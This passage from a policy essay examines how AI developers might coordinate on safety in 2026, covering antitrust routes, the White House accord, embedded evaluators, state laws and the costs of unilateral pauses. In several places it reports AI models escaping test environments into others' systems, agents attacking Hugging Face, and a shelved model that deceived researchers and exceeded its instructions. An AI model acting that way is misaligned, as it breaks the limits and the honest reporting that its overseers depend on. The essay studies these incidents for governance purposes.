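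A limit that applied only to the most capable models would be fairer to newcomers, who could improve freely until they got close to the frontier. The limit would then have to cover them too, because in the race models a close rival is the one most able to make the leader abandon its precautions. If only the leaders wrote and enforced the agreement, they would have a say over when their new competitors had to slow down. This is a good reason to have somebody else decide, but it doesn't show that the safety argument is false, because a rule that benefits a company can also be one the public needs.

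### Ways to cooperate without an exemption

Companies have several other ways to work together, and most of them are better suited to testing and research than to a joint slowdown.

| Route | What it allows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidelines | Joint research and testing of kinds that the agencies describe in advance | Private plaintiffs can still sue |
| Review letter or advisory opinion | A specific plan that an agency has examined | Other plans, and protection from private lawsuits |
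| Research joint venture | Shared experiments, testing and research data, with lower potential damages | Agreements to restrict output |
| Standards body | Common tests and definitions | Using the standard to shut out rivals or limit output |
| Government rules | Compulsory tests, waiting periods or speed limits for everyone | Anything that the government hasn't decided to require |
| Independent decisions | Any slowdown that a company chooses for itself | Promises between competitors |

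The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, used to publish guidelines on collaboration between competitors, including "safety zones" for projects unlikely to do harm. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they were out of date. Andrew Ferguson, who voted against the withdrawal as a commissioner and later became the FTC's chair, might be open to replacing them. Felstead suggests that new guidelines could promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

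A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which explains how the department views a particular plan. This would suit a detailed scheme, such as a common test followed by a short pause for any model that failed. But the companies would have to wait for the reply, and a favourable letter wouldn't stop a customer from suing.

Congress created another route with the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to judge qualifying research ventures under the rule of reason and limits damages to actual losses. But the act expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would amend it to allow restrictions that are demonstrably linked to reducing a risk, provided that the process is transparent, temporary and open to review. He also suggests copying a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust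 liability. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a similar measure for data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage, and Kitson reports that their bill was included in a defence act. The bill would make warnings easier to share but wouldn't authorise a slowdown.

Standards bodies can write common tests, but they can also be misused by leading companies. In *Allied Tube* (1988), a maker of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members, who voted against approving a rival plastic product. The Supreme Court held that the company could be liable, even though governments often adopted the association's rules as law. A standard for frontier AI would be safer from an antitrust challenge if outsiders helped write it and it measured danger without limiting how quickly anyone could advance.

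If a developer slows down entirely on its own, there is no agreement to prosecute. Its rivals may respond by slowing down too, as the firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's models. Embedded evaluators could make this easier by publishing reliable reports on each company. But the first developer to slow down would still bear the unilateral cost until its rivals reacted.

Executives would also have to be careful about what they said. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, over remarks the company made on a public call with investors. The agency considered them an invitation to its rival to end a price war. A chief executive who announces "we will slow down if you do" could face a similar accusation. Stating only what the company has already decided would be safer, although it would reassure rivals less about the future.

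### How much the law really deters

Many antitrust specialists think the existing law is flexible enough. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) presents the views of experts from across the political spectrum. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common view was that agency guidance would be useful.

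Some of the Chamber's contributors worried about precedent. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for standards that restricted competition. Another thought the agencies had neither the authority nor the expertise to trade off competition against other goals, and that accepting safety as a justification would invite many other justifications. A third thought the major developers' incentives had already proved inadequate and that the government should regulate the developers directly.

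Felstead replies that uncertainty can deter companies even from cooperation that a court would eventually approve. For example, in the first four-developer game, each developer gains 6 if all of them take the precaution. Suppose each also faces a one-in-four chance of losing a lawsuit over damages of 10. With treble damages, it would have to pay 30, so the expected cost is 7.5 and the pact isn't worth joining. With single damages, the expected cost falls to 2.5, and each developer is still 3.5 better off.

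There is less evidence about how often this happens. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models they had already released, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason. They could also have been protecting trade secrets. The law evidently doesn't prevent all useful cooperation, since three of the companies worked together for weeks in 2026 without an exemption, and the Frontier Model Forum's members were already exchanging warnings.

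Antitrust law is a more credible obstacle to a shared speed limit, which would carry the greatest legal risk and nobody has agreed to. Yet the companies might have failed to agree on one anyway, because each would have wanted a limit that suited its own position. They could test the legal explanation by publishing a precise proposal and asking the Justice Department to review it. A refusal would show that the law, or the government's view of it, stood in the way of the proposal. If the answer was favourable and the companies still didn't slow down, they would find it harder to blame the law.

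### The position in December

By his second essay on pacing, published on 30 November, Amodei was asking for federal legislation with speed limits on recursive self-improvement and broader pacing of the frontier. Such a law would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies obeying it wouldn't need to make an agreement with each other.

Amodei also wanted the law to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic had adopted a 14-day wait for itself. An inspector could check compliance with either rule using dated records of how the company used its models, which is far easier than deciding whether progress has become too fast. But the 14-day wait applies only to Anthropic, and the longer one is still a proposal.

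Amodei wasn't asking for immunity from other kinds of lawsuit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that compliance with an AI law shouldn't protect a company from liability for harm, and that states should be free to go further in most areas. This makes the accusation that he wants regulation to keep out competitors somewhat less persuasive, although strict rules can still favour companies that can afford to follow them.

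Kitson had reported in September that Congress was unlikely to pass AI rules before the end of the year, and that Trump had dismissed warnings of existential danger as fabrications. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Democrats will take control of both houses in January. That may improve the chances of a law. Meanwhile, the White House had issued its own accord with the industry, which called for inspections like those in Amodei's first step.

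## From voluntary accord to legal duty

If every developer has to take the same precaution, none of them bears its cost alone. By December 2026, six American companies had signed a safety accord with the White House, Anthropic had let in outside inspectors, and several developers were discussing an industry regulator. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had passed laws. These arrangements differ mainly in who checks on developers and what developers lose if they don't comply.

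### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after Trump's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. They agreed that developers of frontier models should have four layers of control:

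1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also stop models from getting into other computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
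4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The clause about getting into other systems followed Anthropic's report of four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar failures.

The second and fourth layers fill a gap, since Stelling and colleagues had found that seven of twelve safety frameworks didn't mention internal audits. But the four layers don't include a limit on risk. A company could monitor its model perfectly, learn that it was dangerous, report this to the board and release it anyway.

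The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, nine weeks after the signing, when the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the government's AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company must set up its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. A company must therefore hire its auditor a month before it needs any standards for the auditor to apply. The auditor has no deadline for finishing, and according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), there is also none for fully implementing the safeguards.

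The accord relies mainly on an outside auditor for verification, and the company hires that auditor, which is a known weakness of private auditing. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In an experiment, some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a common fund and knew their readings might be rechecked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The White House could copy most of this design cheaply, for example by collecting the fees and assigning the auditors itself.

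A company that breaks the accord faces no stated penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The task force was sterner when it began work in October, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The threat is credible because the government had ordered Anthropic to suspend a model in June. But a company can't tell in advance what the penalty for a breach would be, or whether a company on better terms with the White House would get a lighter one.

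The signatories include xAI, which never joined the Frontier Model Forum, but not Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer. Faisal reports that the task force will now communicate with the companies through the Forum. This is odd because neither SpaceX nor Nvidia was among the Forum's six members in the summer.

The signatories and their advisers disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start". Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) describes it as in many ways a positive step, but one that left other questions about governing frontier AI open. The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the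 four steps into law.

### Inspectors inside the company

Embedded evaluators can learn much more than ordinary outside testers. An outside tester typically gets limited time with a nearly finished model, and so can't find out about a more capable model that the company hasn't mentioned. An evaluator with employee-like access can see which models the company is training, read internal discussions, check how researchers use new models, and ask the researchers about it.

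According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day the accord was signed that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An evaluator who worked alongside the staff might well have known about those warnings, while someone who only tested the finished models probably would not have. The evaluator would also have had no manager at OpenAI to overrule them.

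This access matters to rivals because they have to judge whether a promise is being kept by the absence of reported breaches. Suppose a developer has promised not to use its newest model for research until it has finished testing it, and a rival thinks there is an even chance it will keep its word. If outsiders would discover only one breach in five, hearing of no breach raises the rival's confidence to 56 percent. If embedded evaluators would discover nine in ten and never raised a false alarm, it rises to 91 percent. In the four-developer assurance game, acting was worthwhile for a developer only if each of the other three was at least about 86 percent likely to act. Good inspection could therefore be enough to make cooperation rational in that game, without any penalty.

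Evaluators can also report quickly, which would reduce the overshoot that delays cause in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports every three to six months, whereas an on-site evaluator could confirm within days that a training run had stopped.

Secrecy limits how much of this information can reach a rival, as it did with METR's October assessment of Anthropic. Evaluators can partly avoid this by publishing a conclusion without the evidence, such as "the company has kept to its waiting period". Rivals then have to trust the evaluator, and they would have more reason to if one organisation inspected all of them using the same test and no company could choose or dismiss its inspectors.

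Evaluators can't block a company's decisions, and a company that lets them in voluntarily can ask them to leave. But if a company removed its evaluators just as it finished an unusually capable model, its rivals and the government would have good reason to suspect that it was breaking a promise.

Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Altman had promised in September that OpenAI would have them too. Amodei also described the White House accord as advocating similar steps across the industry, but this overstates the accord's third layer, which calls only for an outside auditor or evaluator. A company could meet that requirement by hiring an accounting firm to review its paperwork for a few weeks, without giving outsiders lasting access to its unreleased models and the people who build them, as it would have to do to match Anthropic.

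Amodei thinks competition for recruits might lead other companies to follow. When somebody joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This could plausibly spread practices that are easy to adopt. Embedded evaluators are riskier because they may see trade secrets and embarrassing mistakes, so a company with more to hide would need a stronger reason to admit them.

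### A regulator modelled on FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees American brokerage firms. The industry funds it, and it isn't part of the government, but it has considerable power over its members. FINRA and its predecessors have relied on people from the industry to write rules, inspect firms, investigate violations, and discipline or even expel members (Cato Institute, 2026).

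FINRA gets this power from American securities law, which requires almost every brokerage that deals with the public to belong to it. A firm that FINRA expels therefore generally has to leave the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA, reviews its rules and keeps authority over the most important decisions, so brokerages can't simply agree to weaken a rule that the SEC wants to keep.

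The idea of copying FINRA for AI spread quickly in 2026. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) says that he proposed a federally supervised version in April and that Google adopted the structure in June under the name "FARO". According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Demis Hassabis followed on 14 July with a plan for a US-led Frontier AI Standards Body. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also wanted such a body, and Fortune (2026) reported that support was building. By mid-September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment, according to a CNN report cited in Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026).

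The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would need a legal basis to have FINRA's power. If the companies set it up on their own, a developer that disliked a decision could resign and keep selling its models. In the first four-developer game, a developer gains 6 by skipping the precaution, so expulsion deters it only if membership is worth more than 6. Shared test methods and a good reputation are unlikely to be worth that much to a company that could overtake its rivals.

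Congress could make membership valuable by requiring it of every company that sells frontier models in the United States. The federal government could also buy AI only from members. Expelled companies would then lose federal sales without the need for a new regulator, though this would matter little to a developer with few government customers. Insurance might have a similar effect, as it does for nuclear plants.

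Even with a legal basis, an AI body would be easier for its members to influence than FINRA is. FINRA has thousands of member firms, so it could lose almost any one of them without serious harm. An AI regulator funded equally by five developers would get a fifth of its budget from each. Those developers would also employ most of the people who understand the models well enough to regulate them. A public agency with the power to reject weak rules would therefore be even more important for AI than it is for brokerages.

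In July it was still unclear who would play that part. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) noted that nobody had settled which tests the body would run, how it would raise money, or what role the SEC would have. Although the administration was considering this body, the White House had also proposed a legislative framework that would avoid creating new regulatory bodies, according to the summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). The deadlines the companies accepted in December don't require them to join or establish a standards authority.

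### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that policymakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait too long may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law therefore lets companies design their own precautions but requires them to disclose the supporting evidence, so that the government can check their claims and write better rules later. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

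| Law | Who has the main duties | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
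| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, with a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice (since August 2025) | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 operations | Assess and reduce severe risks; keep the model secure; report serious incidents to the regulator |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts New York's maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation. The maximum is $3 million for later violations in New York and $1 million per violation in California. OpenAI, with reported revenue of about $25 billion a year, takes in $1 million roughly every 21 minutes. Holding back a new model for a month could easily cost it more than the fine, since losing only 1 percent of that month's revenue would mean a loss of about $21 million. A developer whose only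 reason to wait was the fine would therefore release the model.

A violation can still hurt a developer in other ways. The state's attorney general would have to bring a case, and lawyers for customers or victims could use the findings from that case. Employees who report a danger have legal protection, which makes a breach harder to hide. A developer that breaks several rules can also face several fines.

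The European penalties are larger. The European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with OpenAI's revenue, 3 percent would be about $750 million, which is enough to influence a decision about a single release. The code of practice is voluntary. Signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets its obligations under the AI Act, while a company that doesn't sign must show this by other means. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

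### Whether the laws reward weaker promises

A legal duty to follow one's own policy makes a strict policy riskier to publish. A developer that promises a certain safeguard in its safety framework, then finds a year later that it can't afford it, could be fined for going without it. Another developer in the same position would break no rule if its framework said only that it "may consider" the safeguard. Lawyers at both companies will probably recommend the second wording for future policies.

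SB 53 makes it easy to act on that advice. A large developer that changes its framework in an important way must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but no one has to approve those reasons. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect. It gave other reasons, and the timing doesn't show that the law played any part. But the law did nothing to prevent the withdrawal, and it would have made breaking the promise more expensive than withdrawing it.

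If a $1 million fine is too small to make OpenAI keep a costly promise, it is also too small to be a major reason not to make one. The embarrassment of an official finding might matter more, and it also falls hardest on the company that promised the most.

The laws do clearly help with the companies that have the weakest policies. Eight of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments never published a safety framework, and they faced no consequences. California now requires large frontier developers to have a policy that covers, among other subjects, how they decide that a risk is catastrophic, how they protect their models from theft, and how they handle danger from models they use internally. Overall, the laws will probably improve the worst policies and make the companies with the best ones more cautious about what they promise.

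A duty to meet a fixed standard avoids this problem, because a company can't escape it by promising less. Deadlines for reporting incidents work this way, and so would a ban on releasing models that are too dangerous. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from deploying a frontier model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", but lawmakers dropped the ban when they rewrote the bill to resemble California's law.

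The argument for dropping the provision on unreasonable risk was that nobody could say what level of risk was unreasonable. The objection is fair, since developers' own frameworks don't define that level either. But courts judge whether drivers, doctors and drug companies acted reasonably without a numerical limit, and uncertainty about where the line fell would itself have made a developer hesitate before releasing a model that its own staff considered dangerous.

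European law is somewhere in between. The AI Act requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so the regulator can find a policy inadequate even if the company follows it exactly. The code of practice also requires every signatory to examine four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk, but they have to justify those criteria to a regulator that can impose a large fine.

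The audits in Illinois could help in a similar way. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the law as the first state law to require annual audits. An auditor who only checks whether a developer follows its own framework will give a good report to a company that follows a weak framework. If auditors compared developers with each other, or with a shared standard, a vague policy would be less of an advantage.

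### Thresholds based on computing power

California and New York use a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which models count as frontier models. Lawmakers chose computing power because a developer can measure it before a model exists, and because for years the most capable models also took the most computation to train.

The connection between training compute and capability has weakened. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms and said that outsiders had typically overestimated how much computing power Anthropic used.

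If Anthropic counts training compute the way SB 53 does, most of its 2026 models aren't frontier models under the law, which doesn't require a report when the company releases one of them. But its count may differ from the legal one. California's definition adds up the compute for the original training run and all later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, including work on an earlier model that the developer built the new one from. A company that counts each stage separately would get a lower number.

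Anthropic probably remains a frontier developer under the law, because a single model above the threshold of 10^26 operations is enough to qualify. Its published framework covers its models regardless of size, so its legal duty to follow that framework may extend to the smaller ones. Legal protection would then depend on what each company chose to promise. A competitor could limit its framework to models above the threshold and have no such duty for an equally dangerous model below it.

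The gap will widen if algorithms keep improving. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by three quarters each year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026 will take 5 × 10^25 in 2027. A second developer could then build a model with the same dangerous abilities and have fewer obligations than the first.

Europe's threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of California's, so it should still cover many models that California's misses. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities justify it. California's law has a slower process, in which a state department reviews the definitions every year and recommends changes to the legislature. Singer and colleagues treat which companies to cover as one of the choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

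One solution is to cover every general-purpose model from a developer above a certain size, measured by revenue or total spending on AI research. Such a rule would be harder to avoid by training more efficiently. It would miss a small company with a dangerous model, so lawmakers would also need a test of what a model can do. But somebody would have to run that test before anyone knew whether the law applied.

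### Amodei's proposal for a federal law

In his second essay on pacing, Amodei set out five principles for federal legislation: requirements to assess risks, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The first three would turn what some states require and some companies already do into a national requirement. The last two would limit how fast developers can advance, which no current American law does.

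A law could also require more caution than the developers want, because Congress could base the limit on the harm to everyone, not only on the companies' own losses.

The most specific of the proposed speed limits would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Its effect depends on how much the new model helps. Suppose a developer needs 180 days to build its next model with its existing AI tools, or 90 days with its newest model. With a 90-day wait, it would do half the work with the existing tools during the wait, then the other half with the newest model in 45 days, for a total of 135 days instead of 90. With the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted for itself, the total would be only 97 days.

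If the newest model made research ten times as fast, the next model would take 18 days without a wait and 99 days with a 90-day wait. So the rule delays developers fairly little while AI speeds up research modestly, but a great deal if AI begins to improve itself very quickly. This suits a rule meant for an emergency that might not happen.

Developers could look for ways around the wait. A company might call its newest system an update to an old model to avoid starting the wait. It might also claim that its researchers were using the model only for safety work, though such work often improves a model's performance too. And if a company released a model to the public before the wait ended, competitors could use it for their own research while its maker could not, unless the law covered them too. Embedded evaluators would help because they could see what researchers did with the model, which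 is a good reason to adopt the third and fourth principles together.

The broader limit on pace is much less developed. Judging by Kaplan's figures, a cap on training computation would not restrict the main source of recent progress. A limit on capabilities would address the danger more directly, but capabilities would be hard to measure, as Anthropic found with its own threshold. A regulator would have less information than Anthropic had and would face companies with a strong interest in a favourable measurement.

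Legal duties also face political resistance. Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, and the White House's proposed framework would override state AI laws. If Congress passed that framework without strong federal duties, developers would have fewer obligations than they have now. Critics also suspect Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect its position, as they did when it asked for an antitrust waiver.

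The hardest objection to an American law is that it doesn't apply in other countries. In the example with a 90-day wait, an equally capable foreign developer that ignored the rule would gain 45 days with each new model and close a six-month gap after four models. Amodei opposes a complete stop because he accepts that the United States shouldn't let authoritarian states build the most powerful AI first. He wants Washington to keep its export controls on China while it seeks an agreement on safety. The two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help them deal with an accident but wouldn't let either check whether the other had slowed down.

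## What precaution has cost developers that took it alone

Anthropic's and OpenAI's competitor clauses, the agreement to slow down and the calls for a federal law all rest on the assumption that a developer loses heavily by acting alone. Until 2026 there were few cases to test this against. Since April of that year, several developers have held back models, delayed training or moved staff to safety work, and the visible loss has usually been a few weeks or a little performance, which is less than the developers' warnings would suggest. But companies tend to choose precautions with losses they can bear, and none has yet stopped for long while its rivals carried on.

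### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known promise to spend a fixed amount on safety. *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people. The company promised to dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years.

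OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, ten months after forming it and within days of Sutskever and Leike announcing that they were leaving. The remaining members moved to other research groups. Leike wrote on social media that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Later that month, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

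The promise was also hard to check. Kahn's sources said OpenAI had never explained how it would calculate the 20 percent, or whether the team would get equal amounts each year or most of it at the end. Because OpenAI based the figure on what it had secured by July 2023, the promise would have become less of a burden as the company grew. For example, if OpenAI had started with 100 units of computing power a year in 2023 and tripled its supply every year, the team's 20 units a year would have fallen from 20 percent of the total in 2023 to 2.2 percent in 2025.

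If Kahn's sources were right, OpenAI's leaders preferred to use the chips elsewhere even though the promised share would have shrunk. This shows that safety research competes with products inside a company, but it doesn't show what OpenAI would have given up by keeping the promise, because OpenAI never kept it. Breaking the promise also hurt OpenAI, because Leike, one of the field's best-known safety researchers, joined its direct competitor Anthropic before the end of the month.

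### What developers disclose about safety spending

Anthropic reported that it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work starting in April 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Each team had to meet certain security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs. In November the company said it had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others. These people came mainly from the teams that build its models, so the later transfers probably slowed Anthropic's progress more per person than the earlier ones.

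The numbers can't be added up to give the size of Anthropic's safety staff because they cover only transfers, some of them temporary, and because reliability work helps ordinary customers as well as reducing severe risks. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute found no evidence in the summer of 2026 that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

Information about computing power is scarcer. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was shifting resources towards safety. By November the company was monitoring its models across most uses, including every internal use that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Monitoring on that scale means continuing to pay for the systems that check the models and the people who respond to alerts.

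The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. That could explain some of the reduction, but automated tests are less likely than human testers to find a danger that nobody thought to look for.

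No leading developer is known to publish what share of its computing power or payroll goes to safety, or how often it refuses its safety teams' requests. Such figures would mean little without a common definition of safety work, since a developer could count all reliability work as safety. Embedded evaluators could apply one definition to every company and publish only the percentages. Until somebody does this, outsiders can judge what developers give up for precaution better from delayed models than from budgets.

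### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. The Future of Life Institute notes that the model could write working attacks without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50 a run. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

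The restriction therefore cost Anthropic about two months of general sales. If an immediate release would have raised its revenue by 10 percent, waiting cost it about 1.7 percent of a year's revenue, less whatever the selected organisations paid. The loss could be higher if companies that couldn't get Mythos signed long contracts with a competitor.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. This suggests that a two-month wait was unlikely to erase Anthropic's whole advantage, though the estimate doesn't measure its lead over OpenAI.

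OpenAI didn't have unrestricted access to the market either. In June the Trump administration asked it to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval for each customer (Stan, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, 2026). By September both OpenAI and Anthropic were sometimes releasing models to selected partners first. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic's example, but the government's request is an equally good explanation. A developer loses less by restricting itself when the government is likely to restrict the next developer too.

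### Training pauses after the summer's accidents

OpenAI paused training for two weeks in August after its agents attacked Hugging Face. On 1 September, Anthropic disclosed that it had slowed down too. For several weeks, it had stopped training unreleased models in higher-risk environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that some of these environments were still out of use and that Anthropic's product teams had stopped developing new features so they could work on security.

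Both companies were responding to incidents that came to light in July, so their pauses probably overlapped. If so, neither had several weeks to advance while the other was paused, and the effect was close to that of a coordinated slowdown. But the pauses resulted from similar accidents rather than a pact, and Anthropic announced its pause only afterwards.

OpenAI says its decision to pause training and evaluation carries a competitive cost, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Its customers showed little sign of it. Ten days after Anthropic's disclosure, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because use of Astra was straining its computing capacity.

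A developer without enough chips to serve all its potential customers loses fewer sales from a delay. But safety experiments cost it more, because they use chips that could be earning money. If OpenAI had to turn away 100,000 subscribers to free up chips for safety work, it would lose $20 million a month, or about 1 percent of its revenue, based on the reported figure of $25 billion a year.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, called the pauses a good first step. But he told Nolan that developers needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than ad hoc decisions.

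### OpenAI's shelved model

In late September, OpenAI gave up its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was more persistent at completing tasks, but it also tried to deceive researchers and went beyond what they asked it to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so its customers waited about two to six weeks longer for an upgrade, depending on when in October the company had planned to release GPT-6.1. If the upgrade would have raised OpenAI's revenue by 5 percent, a month's delay cost it roughly $100 million. The loss may well have been smaller, because OpenAI already had new products to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before the cancellation (Gangwar,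 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

Google may have gained from OpenAI's absence. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first overall on 28 October, when only selected users had access to it. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so OpenAI evidently stayed in the leading group. Nobody outside OpenAI knows where GPT-6.1 Astra would have ranked, so it is impossible to say whether the decision kept the company out of first place.

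The decision is also an imperfect test of altruism, because OpenAI had an ordinary commercial reason to keep the model off the market. Business customers don't want software that lies about its work or opens applications without permission. OpenAI also announced the decision the day before AI executives met Trump at the White House, when evidence of responsibility was especially useful. No rival is publicly known to have shelved a model in response. Anthropic announced a delay two months later but gave its own reasons.

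### Moonshot's missing training data

Moonshot, a Chinese developer that never signed the Seoul commitments, removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data as a precaution before releasing the model in October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The model's predecessor had scored 33 percent.

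Moonshot therefore gave up 9.5 points of a possible 57.5-point improvement, or about a sixth. Customers who want a model with hacking skills for legitimate security work may have gone elsewhere. But the model's overall position didn't suffer much. Sebastian Raschka found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that it led open-weight models on an Artificial Analysis index on 3 December. There is no evidence yet that a rival gained customers from the change or copied it.

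Moonshot gave up little by taking this precaution, partly because the precaution was modest. A model that scores 81 percent is still far more useful to an attacker than its predecessor. Moonshot also published the weights in November, so a skilled user could try to train the missing knowledge back in. Still, choosing training data is one of the few safeguards available to a developer that releases its weights.

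### Anthropic's measures in November

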